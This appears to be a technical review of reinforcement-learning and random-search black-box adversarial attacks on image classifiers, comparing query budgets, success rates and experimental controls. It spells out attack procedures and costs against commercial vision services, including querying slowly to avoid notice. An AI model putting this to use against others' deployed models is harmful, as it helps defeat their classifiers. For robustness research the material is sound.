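A normal distribution poorly describes where the useful pixels are. It has one peak, so it can concentrate on one part of the image or spread out over all of it, but it can't give two distant corners a higher probability than the area between them.

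Song, GO and colleagues (2026), two of whom also created RFPAR, encountered this limit when attacking semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. In *SegPAR*, they found that RFPAR spent its queries on a few easily attacked regions and neglected the rest. They also objected that its way of drawing positions implicitly assumes a rectangular region, although real objects have irregular outlines.

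SegPAR's network instead scores every position. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, positions outside the chosen object get zero, and the attack samples its pixels from the resulting map. This map ranks pixels explicitly, which RFPAR's policy never does.

On Cityscapes street scenes, with about 1,000 queries per image, SegPAR changed 3.3% of the pixels and lowered the overlap between DeepLabv3's predictions and the correct labels from 0.798 to 0.101. RFPAR, adapted to the task, changed 4.5% of the pixels and lowered the overlap to 0.176. SegPAR also handles each class of object separately and uses a different reward, so the improvement isn't necessarily due to the map.

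### A critic that predicts the target's reply

REINFORCE normally uses each reply from the target for one update of the policy. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, get more updates from each reply by training a stand-in for the target. Their attack, RIBA, has an actor, which proposes changes to the image, and a critic, which learns to predict the reward for any proposed change. Once the critic has learned something, the actor can train on its predictions without querying the target.

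RIBA is a bounded dense attack, so it doesn't select pixels. It learns how the target responds to a pattern of small changes over the whole image. For an image x and a pattern δ, the altered image is

x′ = clip(x + ε × tanh δ),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and clip keeps the colours valid. The reward is the logarithm of the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. It equals the margin loss computed from logits with the sign reversed, and the attack succeeds when it rises above zero.

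Both parts are tiny. On CIFAR-10, the critic takes the 3,072 values of a pattern, passes them through a single hidden layer of six units and outputs one number. It has about 18,000 weights. The actor isn't a network at all. It stores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the 3,072 values, and draws a pattern as

δ = μ + σ × ξ,

where ξ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. Neither part looks at the image, since both serve only one image and start from scratch for the next.

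After trying five random patterns, the attack repeats these steps:

1. Draw a pattern from the actor and query the target with it. Stop if the target misclassifies the image.
2. Store the pattern and its reward with all the earlier ones.
3. Update the critic 40 times on stored pairs, reducing the average of (Q(δ) − r)², where Q(δ) is its prediction and r the true reward.
4. Update the actor 120 times, reducing the average of α log π(δ) − Q(δ).

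The second term in step 4 moves the actor toward patterns for which the critic predicts a high reward. The first term keeps the patterns varied, so that the actor doesn't settle too early on one whose reward the critic overestimates. The attack adjusts the weight α as it runs. The method is a simplified version of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Why about a hundred replies can be enough

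A small invented case shows how the critic can find a pattern that the attack hasn't tried. Only two values may change, each fully up or fully down:

| First value | Second value | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| down | down | −1.2 |
| up | down | −0.4 |
| down | up | −0.6 |
| up | up | not tried |

Raising the first value adds 0.8 and raising the second adds 0.6. If the effects are additive, raising both gives −1.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.2, which is above zero, so the attack can go straight to the successful pattern.

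With 3,072 values, a hundred replies can't reveal the effect of each one. But the critic only needs a rough direction. Suppose the reward is linear and the attack has tried m random patterns on an image with d values. The replies then determine the gradient only within the space that these patterns span, and the best estimate from them makes an angle with the true gradient whose cosine is about

√(m/d).

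For m = 100 and d = 3,072 this is 0.18, so a step along the estimate achieves 18% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. That may be enough to fool an undefended classifier. GreedyPixel fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier with an epsilon of 4/255 after trying about a quarter of the pixels on average, and RIBA can change all of them by twice as much.

On a 224 by 224 image, the same hundred replies would give a cosine of only 0.026. RIBA avoids this by computing its pattern at 32 by 32 and enlarging it to the size of the image. Krone and colleagues say they do this to save computing time, but the smaller pattern probably saves queries as well. The attack can no longer make fine-grained changes, however.

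### RIBA against random search

On CIFAR-10, Krone and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with an epsilon of 8/255, using the 9,498 test images that the network classified correctly. They compared RIBA with two random-search attacks: Square Attack, which adds random coloured squares, and SimBA, which adds or subtracts one random direction at a time. Each attack could use up to 10,000 queries per image, and the averages and medians cover only successful attacks.

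| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| SimBA | 99.8% | 233 | 116 |

RIBA used 27% fewer queries on average than Square Attack. It had an advantage, though, because Krone and colleagues tuned its settings on this same classifier and ran the other attacks with their recommended settings.

The ImageNet tests are fairer, since only the way of enlarging the pattern changed. They used 1,000 images per target and an epsilon of 0.05:

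| Target | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| Inception-v3 | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception-v3 | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| ViT-B/16 | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |
| ViT-B/16 | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |

Square Attack needed fewer queries on average against both targets. RIBA's only advantage in queries was its median on the transformer, which was 23% lower than Square Attack's. Krone and colleagues attribute this advantage to Square Attack's starting pattern, which suits convolutional networks. RIBA's higher average on the transformer must come from a minority of images that needed a very large number of queries.

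On Inception-v3, the paper finds instead that RIBA is better on difficult images. On the 5% of images that were hardest for each attack, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,779. But RIBA failed on eight images and Square Attack on four. If these averages leave out failures, as the paper's other averages do, the omission favors RIBA, and counting each failure as 10,000 queries would bring both averages to about 3,500.

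Krone and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images, with an average of 1,117 queries. PGD, which uses the target's true gradient, also succeeded on 18. With so few images, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the two attacks may not be equally strong, but RIBA can't be much weaker.

### Which parts of RIBA save queries

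RIBA's ablations used 200 CIFAR-10 images and three random seeds. Removing the logarithm from the reward had the largest effect, raising the average number of queries from 107 to 579, more than either random-search attack needed in the main test. Without the logarithm, saturated probabilities give the critic almost nothing to learn from. RFPAR's reward also uses plain probabilities, so switching to logarithms might improve that attack too.

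The amount of variety also affected the average number of queries, which rose from 107 to 306 with the usual soft actor-critic setting, which is based on the number of values in a pattern. Heavy reuse of each reply had a modest effect. Reducing the actor updates per query from 120 to 20 raised the average only to 120 queries, and increasing them to 160 brought no further gain.

An attacker can also query the target with several patterns at once and train on all the replies together:

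| Patterns per batch | Batches | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 107 |
| 8 | 24 | about 190 |
| 64 | 13 | about 830 |

Larger batches shorten the attack if the service answers a whole batch as fast as a single image, but they don't lower the price if the service charges per image. GreedyPixel's eight versions of a pixel can also be sent together, although Krone and colleagues call batching for a single image unique to RIBA.

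### Keeping the network for the next image

RFPAR resets its network many times during an attack and RIBA starts a new one for every image, but *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps its network. Its label-only attack starts from a heavily altered image that the target already misclassifies. It then restores the original colour values in groups, keeping each restoration only if the target still misclassifies the image.

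The network chooses among seven procedures for restoring values, rather than choosing the values itself. The procedures differ in the order and size of the groups they restore. One of them restores the smallest changes first, in groups of 0.4% of the values that are still altered. Another tries groups of 0.1%, starting with values whose earlier restorations succeeded. The network's input is 56 numbers about the progress of the attack, such as the share of the budget left and the success of recent attempts. None of them describe the image, so what the network learns on one image can apply to the next.

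In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, RLGPA reduced the changes to 1% of the colour values, about 31, on 61% of images. SparseEvo, an evolutionary attack with the same access, did so on 25%. Zhou and colleagues also ran a kind of control that RFPAR lacks, in which they hid the 56 numbers from the network or shuffled them. The results became significantly worse, so the network does use these numbers.

To measure what carries over, they tested the network on a fixed set of images with learning switched off. Its attacks left a median of 165 changed values before training and 23 after training on 40 images.

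## Training an attack policy across many images

Like RLGPA, RLAB and Adversarial Agents keep their networks from one image to the next. This helps only if what a network has learned holds for other images. A list of useful pixels helps little, because the next image may have its subject somewhere else. A network can instead learn to pick out promising pixels in any image, or how to run the search whatever the image shows.

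### RLAB adds and removes noise in the same step

Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, presented RLAB both as an attack and as a way to measure how much noise a classifier can withstand. It divides a 224 by 224 image into 12,544 patches of 2 by 2 pixels and repeats these steps:

1. Test every patch by adding faint random noise to it and recording how far the true class's probability falls. Test the patches that already carry noise by removing it.
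2. Make two lists. One starts with the patches where adding noise lowers the probability most, the other with the patches where removing noise matters least.
3. Let the policy choose a number N, up to 8. Add noise to the first N + 1 patches on the first list and remove it from the first N on the second.
4. Stop if the target misclassifies the image. Otherwise return to step 1.

After a success, a clean-up phase removes any noise that the attack turns out not to need.

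RLAB can correct earlier choices by removing noise, so it looks only one step ahead. Sarkar and colleagues contrast this with board games, where a program has to search many moves ahead because it can't take a move back.

The policy's input, or state, is the two lists, the class probabilities, and the image's L2 distance from the original over the last four steps. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. The policy is a deep Q-network, which predicts the total future reward of each possible action and picks the one with the highest prediction. In this total, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95.

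The reward is the shift in the probabilities divided by the increase in L2 distance. In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of RLAB, the shift is the change in

PD = −1 / log(1/p_true) + Σ 1 / log(1/p_k),

where p_true is the true class's probability and the sum runs over the strongest other classes. In the earlier example with cats, dogs and foxes, the first change raises PD from −1.27 to 0.14, a gain of 1.41. If that change adds 0.1 to the L2 distance, the reward is 14.1. If it adds 0.2, the reward is half as large.

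When the true class has nearly all the probability, this formula exaggerates the signal, whereas RFPAR's reward loses it. A fall in that probability from 0.99995 to 0.99988 raises PD by more than 10,000, so the first steps on a confidently classified image can outweigh all the later ones.

The 2025 version chooses the number of additions and the number of removals separately. It also works with blur, brightness changes and dead pixels instead of noise, and it can choose a different distortion at each step.

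### What RLAB counts as a query

RLAB fooled all three ImageNet classifiers in the 2023 tests on every image, with very low reported query counts:

| Target | RLAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 169 | 401 |
| Inception-V3 | 132 | 352 |
| VGG-16 | 98 | 142 |

Some other attacks came close to RLAB or did better. On ResNet-50, LeBA, which combines a surrogate model with the target model's outputs, averaged 179 queries. On VGG-16, CG-Attack, which transfers a learned distribution of changes from other models, averaged 77 queries, fewer than RLAB, with a 99.4% success rate. For targeted attacks on Inception-V3, the 2025 version reports 180 queries for RLAB and 1,112 for Square Attack.

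These figures almost certainly count steps rather than queries, because a single step takes far more queries than the figures given. The attacker has to submit a separate image for each patch to learn how the target responds to noise there. This takes 12,544 queries before the policy makes its first choice, which already exceeds the stated cap of 3,500 for a whole attack. Sarkar and colleagues also use "steps" and "queries" interchangeably. They call the test of all patches an "inexpensive query" because a graphics processor can run it in parallel, but a remote service would still receive and charge for every image.

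The 2025 paper gives results for several patch sizes on ResNet-50. Multiplying the reported count by the number of patches gives a rough idea of the real cost, without the extra queries for removals:

| Patch size | Patches | Reported queries | Estimated real queries | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12,544 | 178 | 2.2 million | 2.5 |
| 4 × 4 | 3,136 | 197 | 618,000 | 11.3 |
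| 8 × 8 | 784 | 188 | 147,000 | 17.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 196 | 133 | 26,000 | 32.2 |
| 32 × 32 | 49 | 114 | 5,600 | 63.5 |

At Google Cloud's list price, 2.2 million queries would cost more than $3,300 for one image. Larger patches reduce the number of queries but add far more noise, and even with the largest patches, RLAB needs many more queries than Square Attack. RLAB is therefore practical mainly for owners testing a classifier on their own hardware.

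The policy also chooses only how many patches to change, because the attack has already ranked them by testing all of them, using fresh information from the target. The published ablations vary the patch size and the type and strength of the distortion, but none compares the trained policy with changing a fixed number of patches, which would show whether the training helps.

### A policy that picks the pixels itself

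In *Adversarial Agents* (2025), Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues trained a policy that takes an image as input and chooses the colour values to change. Each step uses one query. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against a ResNet50 classifier with 95.7% accuracy.

The state is the current image, its true label and the target's latest scores. The policy, built on a ResNet18 network, chooses three of the 3,072 colour values and changes each by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. Such small changes make the attack slow. Changing 1,000 different values by 0.01 moves the image an L2 distance of only 0.32 and takes at least 334 queries.

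The attack comes in two versions:

- RL Max Loss keeps a change if it lowers the margin loss. The reward is the size of the drop, and the image must stay within an L2 distance of 0.5 from the original.
- RL Min Norm has no fixed limit. It subtracts the increase in L2 distance from the drop in margin loss, keeps the change if the result is positive, and uses the result as the reward. A weight c sets how much the margin loss counts, and the main tests use c = 1.

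Both versions learn through proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Domico and colleagues trained each version ten times. Each training run lasted 5,000 episodes, and each episode was an attack on an image drawn at random from a set of 5,000.

They then compared the trained policies with untrained ones that made random choices under the same rules:

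| Version | Policy | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL Max Loss | Untrained | 59.1% | 1,001 |
| RL Max Loss | Trained | 75.0% | 554 |
| RL Min Norm | Untrained | 60.7% | 961 |
| RL Min Norm | Trained | 86.6% | 608 |

Comparing the trained policy with an untrained one, which is a form of random search, provides a control that RFPAR's experiments lack. Everything else about the attack stays the same, so the difference must come from learning. Training reduced the median number of queries by 45% in one version and 37% in the other, and raised the success rate in both.

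The policies also worked on images they hadn't trained on. On random samples from 5,000 held-out images, RL Max Loss succeeded 75% of the time, the same as on training images, and RL Min Norm 85% of the time, down from 87%. The median number of queries fell slightly for one policy and rose slightly for the other. The policies must therefore have learned something about how this classifier responds to images in general.

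### Adversarial Agents against Square Attack

According to Domico and colleagues, training raised the success rate by 19.4% and lowered the median number of queries by 53.2%, averaged over the two versions. Their comparison with Square Attack gives a smaller reduction in queries:

| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, first 100 episodes | 65.6% | 1,279 | 0.361 |
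| Reinforcement learning, last 100 episodes | 82.2% | 831 | 0.411 |
| Square Attack | 69.1% | 784 | 0.425 |

The median falls by 35% here. The first row may understate the starting point because it already averages over 100 episodes of learning, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

After training, the policies' success rate was 13.1 percentage points higher than Square Attack's, but Square Attack's median query count was still 6% lower. Square Attack also had tighter limits, with maximum L2 distances of 0.40 and 0.45, while RL Max Loss had a fixed limit of 0.5 and RL Min Norm could go further. RL Min Norm accounts for much of the lead. The trained RL Max Loss policy succeeded 75.0% of the time, only about six points above Square Attack, and its looser limit could explain some or all of that difference.

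The comparison with untrained policies is strong evidence that a policy can learn across images, but comparing the trained policy with Square Attack gives only weak evidence that the trained policy is the better attack. Changing three values by a tiny amount is an inefficient use of a query, and training only partly makes up for it.

### Choosing pixels when only the label is visible

Both of these attacks need scores. With only a label, an attacker usually can't see whether a small change helped. Like RLGPA, other label-only sparse attacks therefore start from an image that the target already misclassifies and test which changes they can undo. The label returned by each query shows whether the image is still misclassified.

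*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Pointwise attack to test classifiers of handwritten digits. The attack adds black and white specks until the target misclassifies the image. It then goes through the altered pixels one at a time, restoring each one if the label stays wrong, and repeats this until it can't restore any more.

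The result depends on the order in which the attacker tries to restore pixels. Suppose an attack has altered three pixels, A, B and C, and the target misclassifies the image if C is altered or if both A and B are. If the attacker restores C first, both A and B have to stay altered, but if the attacker restores A and B first, only C does.

Pointwise suits small images. A digit image has 784 pixels, so one pass takes at most 784 queries, but a pass over a fully altered 224 by 224 image takes 50,176 queries. In targeted ImageNet attacks by Zhou and colleagues, Pointwise still left 66% of the colour values altered after 20,000 queries.

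SparseEvo, from the team that later made BruSLeAttack, restores many pixels with one query. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) describes it as an evolutionary search over the same kind of mask, with a 1 for each altered pixel. In a targeted attack, the altered pixels take their colours from a real picture of the chosen class, so the search doesn't have to find colours.

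SparseEvo keeps a population of masks. In each round, it combines the best mask with two others picked at random, switches a random fraction of the 1s to 0, and queries the target with the resulting image. The new mask replaces the worst one in the population if it is fitter. In one example, the attack made an ImageNet classifier label a traffic light as a street sign by altering only 78 pixels.

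### Seven ways to restore an image

Pointwise and SparseEvo use the same procedure from start to finish, although the task changes along the way. At first, most alterations are unnecessary and the attacker can undo them in large groups. Near the end, almost any large group contains a value that the attack needs, so the attacker has to test smaller groups. RLGPA's network chooses between seven procedures as the attack proceeds:

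| Procedure | What it tries to restore first | Group size |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse Primary | Values with the smallest changes | 0.4% |
| Base Primary | Values with the smallest changes | 0.2% |
| Coarse Safe | Random groups with the largest average change | 0.4% |
| Base Safe | Random groups with the largest average change | 0.2% |
| Fine Safe | Random groups with the largest average change | 0.1% |
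| Base Memory | Values with the best record | 0.2% |
| Fine Memory | Values with the best record | 0.1% |

The group size is a fraction of the values still altered, rounded up. After each choice, the attack tests up to 32 groups, using one query for each, and keeps every restoration that leaves the label wrong. It then divides the remaining altered values into new groups and chooses again.

For the Memory procedures, a value's record is

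(accepted tests + 1) / (accepted tests + rejected tests + 2).

An accepted test restores the value and removes it from the list, so the values still on the list have no accepted tests. Their scores are therefore 1/2 before any test, 1/3 after one rejection and 1/4 after two. In effect, Memory tries the values with the fewest rejections first.

Zhou and colleagues explain that the network chooses among seven procedures, rather than pixels or groups, so that each action keeps the same meaning. A deep Q-network learns from stored actions and their rewards. The groups change after every choice, so "restore group 5" would refer to different pixels each time and its stored rewards would be misleading. "Use Base Memory" means the same thing in every image and at every image size, so the same seven procedures work for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

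For each procedure, the network's inputs include the number of values restored per query and the share of uses that restored at least one value, both over the last eight rounds. The reward depends mainly on the share of tested values that the attack restored, with more weight late in the attack. A simpler reward, the number of restored values per query, worked about as well.

### RLGPA against SparseEvo

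RLGPA's 61% success in targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, against 25% for SparseEvo, came from 100 images, a budget of 2,000 queries and a limit of 1% of the colour values. Pointwise succeeded on none. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues used 200 images for each type of attack:

| Target | Attack type | Values changed | Queries | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Untargeted | 0.1% | 2,000 | 21.0% | 76.5% |
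| ResNet50 | Untargeted | 0.1% | 5,000 | 21.5% | 89.0% |
| ViT | Untargeted | 0.1% | 2,000 | 27.0% | 32.5% |
| ViT | Untargeted | 0.1% | 5,000 | 30.0% | 63.0% |
| ResNet50 | Targeted | 0.5% | 10,000 | 11.5% | 27.0% |
| ResNet50 | Targeted | 0.5% | 20,000 | 29.0% | 75.5% |
| ViT | Targeted | 0.5% | 10,000 | 14.0% | 49.0% |
| ViT | Targeted | 0.5% | 20,000 | 15.5% | 73.0% |

The limits favour RLGPA because they count colour values, not pixels. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 1% allows 30 values. SparseEvo's masks switch whole pixels, which have three values each, so it can change only 10 pixels. RLGPA can restore one colour of a pixel and leave the others altered, so its 30 values may be spread over as many as 30 pixels. A limit on pixels would probably narrow the gap between the two methods.

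SparseEvo also does better than RLGPA when queries are scarce and the limit is loose. In targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with 1,000 queries and a limit of 5%, SparseEvo succeeded on 90% of images and RLGPA on 24%. With 2,000 queries, RLGPA succeeded on 99% and SparseEvo on 95%. In untargeted attacks on the ImageNet transformer with 2,000 queries and a limit of 0.5%, SparseEvo succeeded on 74.0% and RLGPA on 51.5%.

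RLGPA more likely needs the larger budget because of its group sizes than because its network improves from image to image, which is the reason Zhou and colleagues suggest. The network sees the same images in the same order whichever point in the attack one measures, so its improvement would not explain why the budget matters. If all 3,072 values start out altered, groups of 0.4% take about 580 queries to reduce the altered values to 5% of the total, even when every restoration succeeds. Groups of 0.2% take about 1,060, more than the smaller budget allows.

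### What RLGPA's network learns

Zhou and colleagues tested the network more thoroughly than most work on learned attacks does. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, with the same starting points and 2,000 queries each, they changed how the attack picks its procedures:

| Choice of procedure | Success rate at 1% | Average values changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 59% | 36 |
| Always Base Memory | 57% | 34 |
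| Fixed schedule | 50% | 33 |
| Trained network, inputs shuffled | 48% | 45 |
| Random | 46% | 38 |
| Trained network, inputs hidden | 44% | 82 |
| Untrained network | 21% | 112 |

The rows with hidden and shuffled inputs show that the network uses its inputs, but using Base Memory throughout gave nearly the same result without a network. The difference of two images in 100 could easily be due to chance, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the network is not significantly better than this rule or the fixed schedule.

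The limit of 32 tests per choice probably explains why Memory matters so much. Once a CIFAR-10 image has 250 or fewer altered values, every group size in the table of procedures rounds up to a single value. Primary then tests the 32 values with the smallest changes. If the attack needs all of them, choosing Primary again repeats the same tests, while Memory moves on to values with fewer rejections.

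The results fit this explanation. Late in the attack, Base Memory restored 0.46 values per query and Base Primary only 0.04. The attack left a median of 173 altered values when it could use only the Primary procedures, and 28 when it could use only the Memory procedures. The rounding also explains why learning to choose the group size didn't help on CIFAR-10, since the sizes are all the same late in the attack.

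In a test on a fixed set of 20 images, training the attack policy on 40 other images reduced the median number of altered values from 165 to 23, and the number fell for every image in the set. After training on 120 images, the median was only slightly lower, at 21.5.

The improvement carried over to images outside the training set, so the network learned something reusable. But it started from a poor baseline, because an untrained network tends to pick one procedure arbitrarily and keep using it, which works much worse than choosing at random. Five untrained networks gave widely different results, and the best of them left a median of only 29 values. Much of the fall from 165 to 23 therefore comes from replacing a bad fixed choice, which an attacker could also do by always choosing Base Memory.

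In a further control, resetting the network for every image reduced the success rate to 21%, the same as for an untrained network. This is weaker evidence about learning across images than it seems, because 2,000 queries allow only about 62 choices and the network doesn't start learning until it has stored 128. The reset version therefore hardly trained at all, and its failure can't be used to judge attacks designed to learn from one image, such as RIBA.

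### When training pays off

If training takes T queries and the trained policy saves s queries per image, training reduces the total number of queries only when the attacker targets more than T/s images. In the earlier illustration, training took 100,000 queries and reduced each attack from 1,000 queries to 200, so the threshold is 125 images. Training would reduce the total from 2 million queries to 500,000 for 2,000 images, but increase it from 50,000 to 110,000 for 50 images.

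The formula assumes that the attacker has no use for the adversarial images produced during training. If the attacker wanted to attack the training images anyway, T is only the number of extra queries that training took compared with the attacker's next best method.

The three attacks account for training in different ways:

| Attack | Treatment of training queries | Rough size of training |
|---|---|---|
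| RLAB | Left out of the reported averages | 7 million steps |
| Adversarial Agents | Shown per episode, without a total | 5 million queries |
| RLGPA | Included in each image's budget in the main tests | 80,000 queries for 40 images |

The estimate for RLAB assumes that training makes one pass over 80% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, at 178 steps each. Even if each step took only one query, RLAB would use just 223 fewer queries per image than Square Attack's 401 on ResNet-50, so it would have to attack about 32,000 images to make up for the queries used in training. If each step took thousands of queries, it would never make up for them.

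For Adversarial Agents, the training estimate is 5,000 episodes of about 1,050 queries each, a figure halfway between the first and last medians. The trained policies use roughly 350 to 450 fewer queries per image than untrained ones, so they would need to attack between 12,000 and 15,000 further images to make up for the queries used in training. This calculation is rough because it uses medians instead of averages. If the attacks on training images count as useful, the policy starts saving queries as soon as it improves on random choices. It never saves queries compared with Square Attack, which has a lower median than the fully trained policy, but it may have a higher success rate.

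RLGPA accounts for training queries most clearly. In its main tests, the network learns from the same queries that carry out the attack, so the results include the early images, on which it had little training. Training beforehand brought no visible benefit. A frozen network trained on 120 other images, using up to 240,000 queries not counted in the reported budget, succeeded on 58% of the control images, compared with 59% for a network that learned during the attacks.

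RLGPA normally uses its whole query budget on every image, so a better policy alters fewer values but doesn't reduce the number of queries. To apply the break-even formula, an attacker would have to set a limit on altered values and count the queries needed to meet it.

### When the target changes

The operator may replace the target model before the policy has saved as many queries as its training used. In the same illustration, if the operator replaces the model every 100 images and the attacker retrains from scratch each time, training adds 1,000 queries per image and saves 800, so the attacker would use fewer queries without it.

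Domico and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train the policy on a surrogate model, or query the target slowly to avoid attention, and then attack at full speed. A surrogate would also let the attacker prepare for a new model without querying it. But in their experiments they train the policy on the same ResNet50 they attack, so the results don't show how well a policy trained on one model would work against another.

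An outdated policy can't make the image worse in either Adversarial Agents or RLGPA, because both attacks test every change on the target before keeping it. But it can waste more queries than using no policy. RLGPA's untrained networks, which have arbitrary preferences, succeeded less than half as often as random choices.

RLGPA's policy seems the most likely to work on a new target, since its inputs contain neither the image nor the classes. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it carries over to new images, but not to a new target, and they say they don't claim broad generalisation. An earlier paper gives the idea some support. *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that its label-only attacks transferred between models, although it leaves very small changes and high-resolution images for later work.

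If the policy doesn't transfer, the cost of retraining it depends on how much it has to learn. At Google Cloud's list price, the 80,000 queries RLGPA used on its first 40 images would cost about $120, and the roughly 5 million queries for Adversarial Agents would cost about $7,500. RLGPA is cheaper to retrain because it only has to learn when to use seven ready-made procedures. On CIFAR-10, though, an attacker could avoid even that cost by always using Base Memory.

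## Query budgets against gradient estimation and random search

An attacker can also save queries without ranking pixels, by measuring or changing many of them at once. Gradient estimation and random search both needed far fewer queries when they used patterns covering whole areas of the image instead of single pixels.

### Gradient estimation

At each step, ZOO, the 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues, picks 128 colour values at random, measures each with two queries, and changes only those values. This avoids a full finite-difference scan. ZOO also designs its changes as a 32 by 32 image and enlarges it to the size of the photograph, so it has 3,072 values to set instead of 268,203. Its untargeted attacks on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 succeeded on 88.9% of images within 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries.

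Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues applied to this problem in 2018, test noise patterns that cover the whole image. The estimate is

gradient of L ≈ (1 / (n × σ)) × Σ δ_i × L(x + σ × δ_i),

where x is the current image, the δ_i are n patterns of random noise and σ sets their strength. The patterns come in opposite pairs, δ and −δ, so each pair contributes δ times the difference between two losses. The attacker then moves every colour value a small, fixed amount in the direction that should lower the loss.

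By the √(m/d) rule, a gradient estimated from 50 pairs of queries on Inception-v3's 268,203 input values has a cosine of only about 0.014 with the true gradient. But a rough estimate can be enough. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) reports that when the direction was set correctly for a random fifth of the values and guessed for the rest, a single step of 0.05 fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. In targeted attacks, NES succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

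*Prior Convictions* also proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Any improvement therefore has to come from prior knowledge, and the paper's own attack, Bandits, uses two kinds:

- The gradient changes slowly during an attack. From one step to the next, the cosine between the old and new gradients was about 0.9, so Bandits keeps a running estimate instead of starting afresh.
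- Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. Bandits therefore estimates one value per colour for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels, which leaves 36 times fewer values.

Bandits uses two queries per step to update a running estimate of the gradient. It adds a random pattern to the estimate, subtracts the same pattern from it, and tests which version is the better direction. It shifts the estimate toward that version and then moves the image along the estimate. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, with at most 10,000 queries per image, Bandits succeeded on 95.4% of images with an average of 1,117 queries, while NES succeeded on 77.8% with an average of 1,735.

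Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, kept ZOO's small image but replaced its 128 separate measurements with one random direction u:

g = b × (f(x + βu) − f(x)) / β × u.

Here f is the quantity to reduce, β is a small step and b is a scaling factor. The estimate takes two queries instead of 256. AutoZOOM enlarges the small pattern to full size either by resizing it or by using an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and restore them. The attacker trains the autoencoder on unlabelled pictures, without querying the target.

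In targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images, the averages up to the first success were:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 76% | 2,226,405 |
| AutoZOOM, resizing | 100% | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 |

Dividing each attack's total queries by its queries per step gives about 8,700 steps for ZOO and 7,100 for AutoZOOM with resizing. The step counts are similar, but each AutoZOOM step used 1/128 as many queries. The tradeoff was that AutoZOOM's changes to the image were about three times as large.

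The autoencoder, the only learned part of the attack, saved just 5% of queries compared with plain resizing on ImageNet. It saved more on CIFAR-10, where the lowest averages were 259 queries with the autoencoder and 624 with resizing. Compression saved 35% to 40% of queries on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, but at least 95% on the larger ImageNet images, where the uncompressed attack never succeeded within 200,000 queries.

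### Random search

SimBA, from Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, doesn't estimate a gradient at all:

1. Pick a direction at random from a fixed list, never the same one twice.
2. Take a step along it and query the target. Keep the step if the true class's probability fell.
3. Otherwise try the same step in the opposite direction, and keep that if it helps.
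4. If neither helps, leave the image as it was and pick another direction.

Each SimBA update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. If every direction on its list is a single colour value, SimBA is a pixel attack that tries pixels in random order. The list can also include smooth wave patterns that spread over the whole image. A step one way or the other lowered the true class's probability for 73% of single colour values and 98% of wave patterns.

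In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, SimBA averaged 1,665 queries with single values and 1,283 with waves, and succeeded on about 98% of images with either. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, waves took slightly more queries than single values, averaging 353 compared with 322. Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision on 50 images, trying to remove the top three labels, and succeeded on 70% of them within 5,000 queries per image.

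Square Attack takes much larger steps. In the version for bounded dense attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues start by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by epsilon in every colour. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour, set the whole square to epsilon above or epsilon below the original values, again at random.
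3. Query the target, and keep the square if the margin loss fell.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. They shrink on a fixed schedule to 3 by 3 pixels after 8,000 queries. With epsilon at 0.05, the attack averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, and failed on at most 0.3% of images. The median on VGG-16 was one query, so the stripes alone fooled that classifier on at least half of the images.

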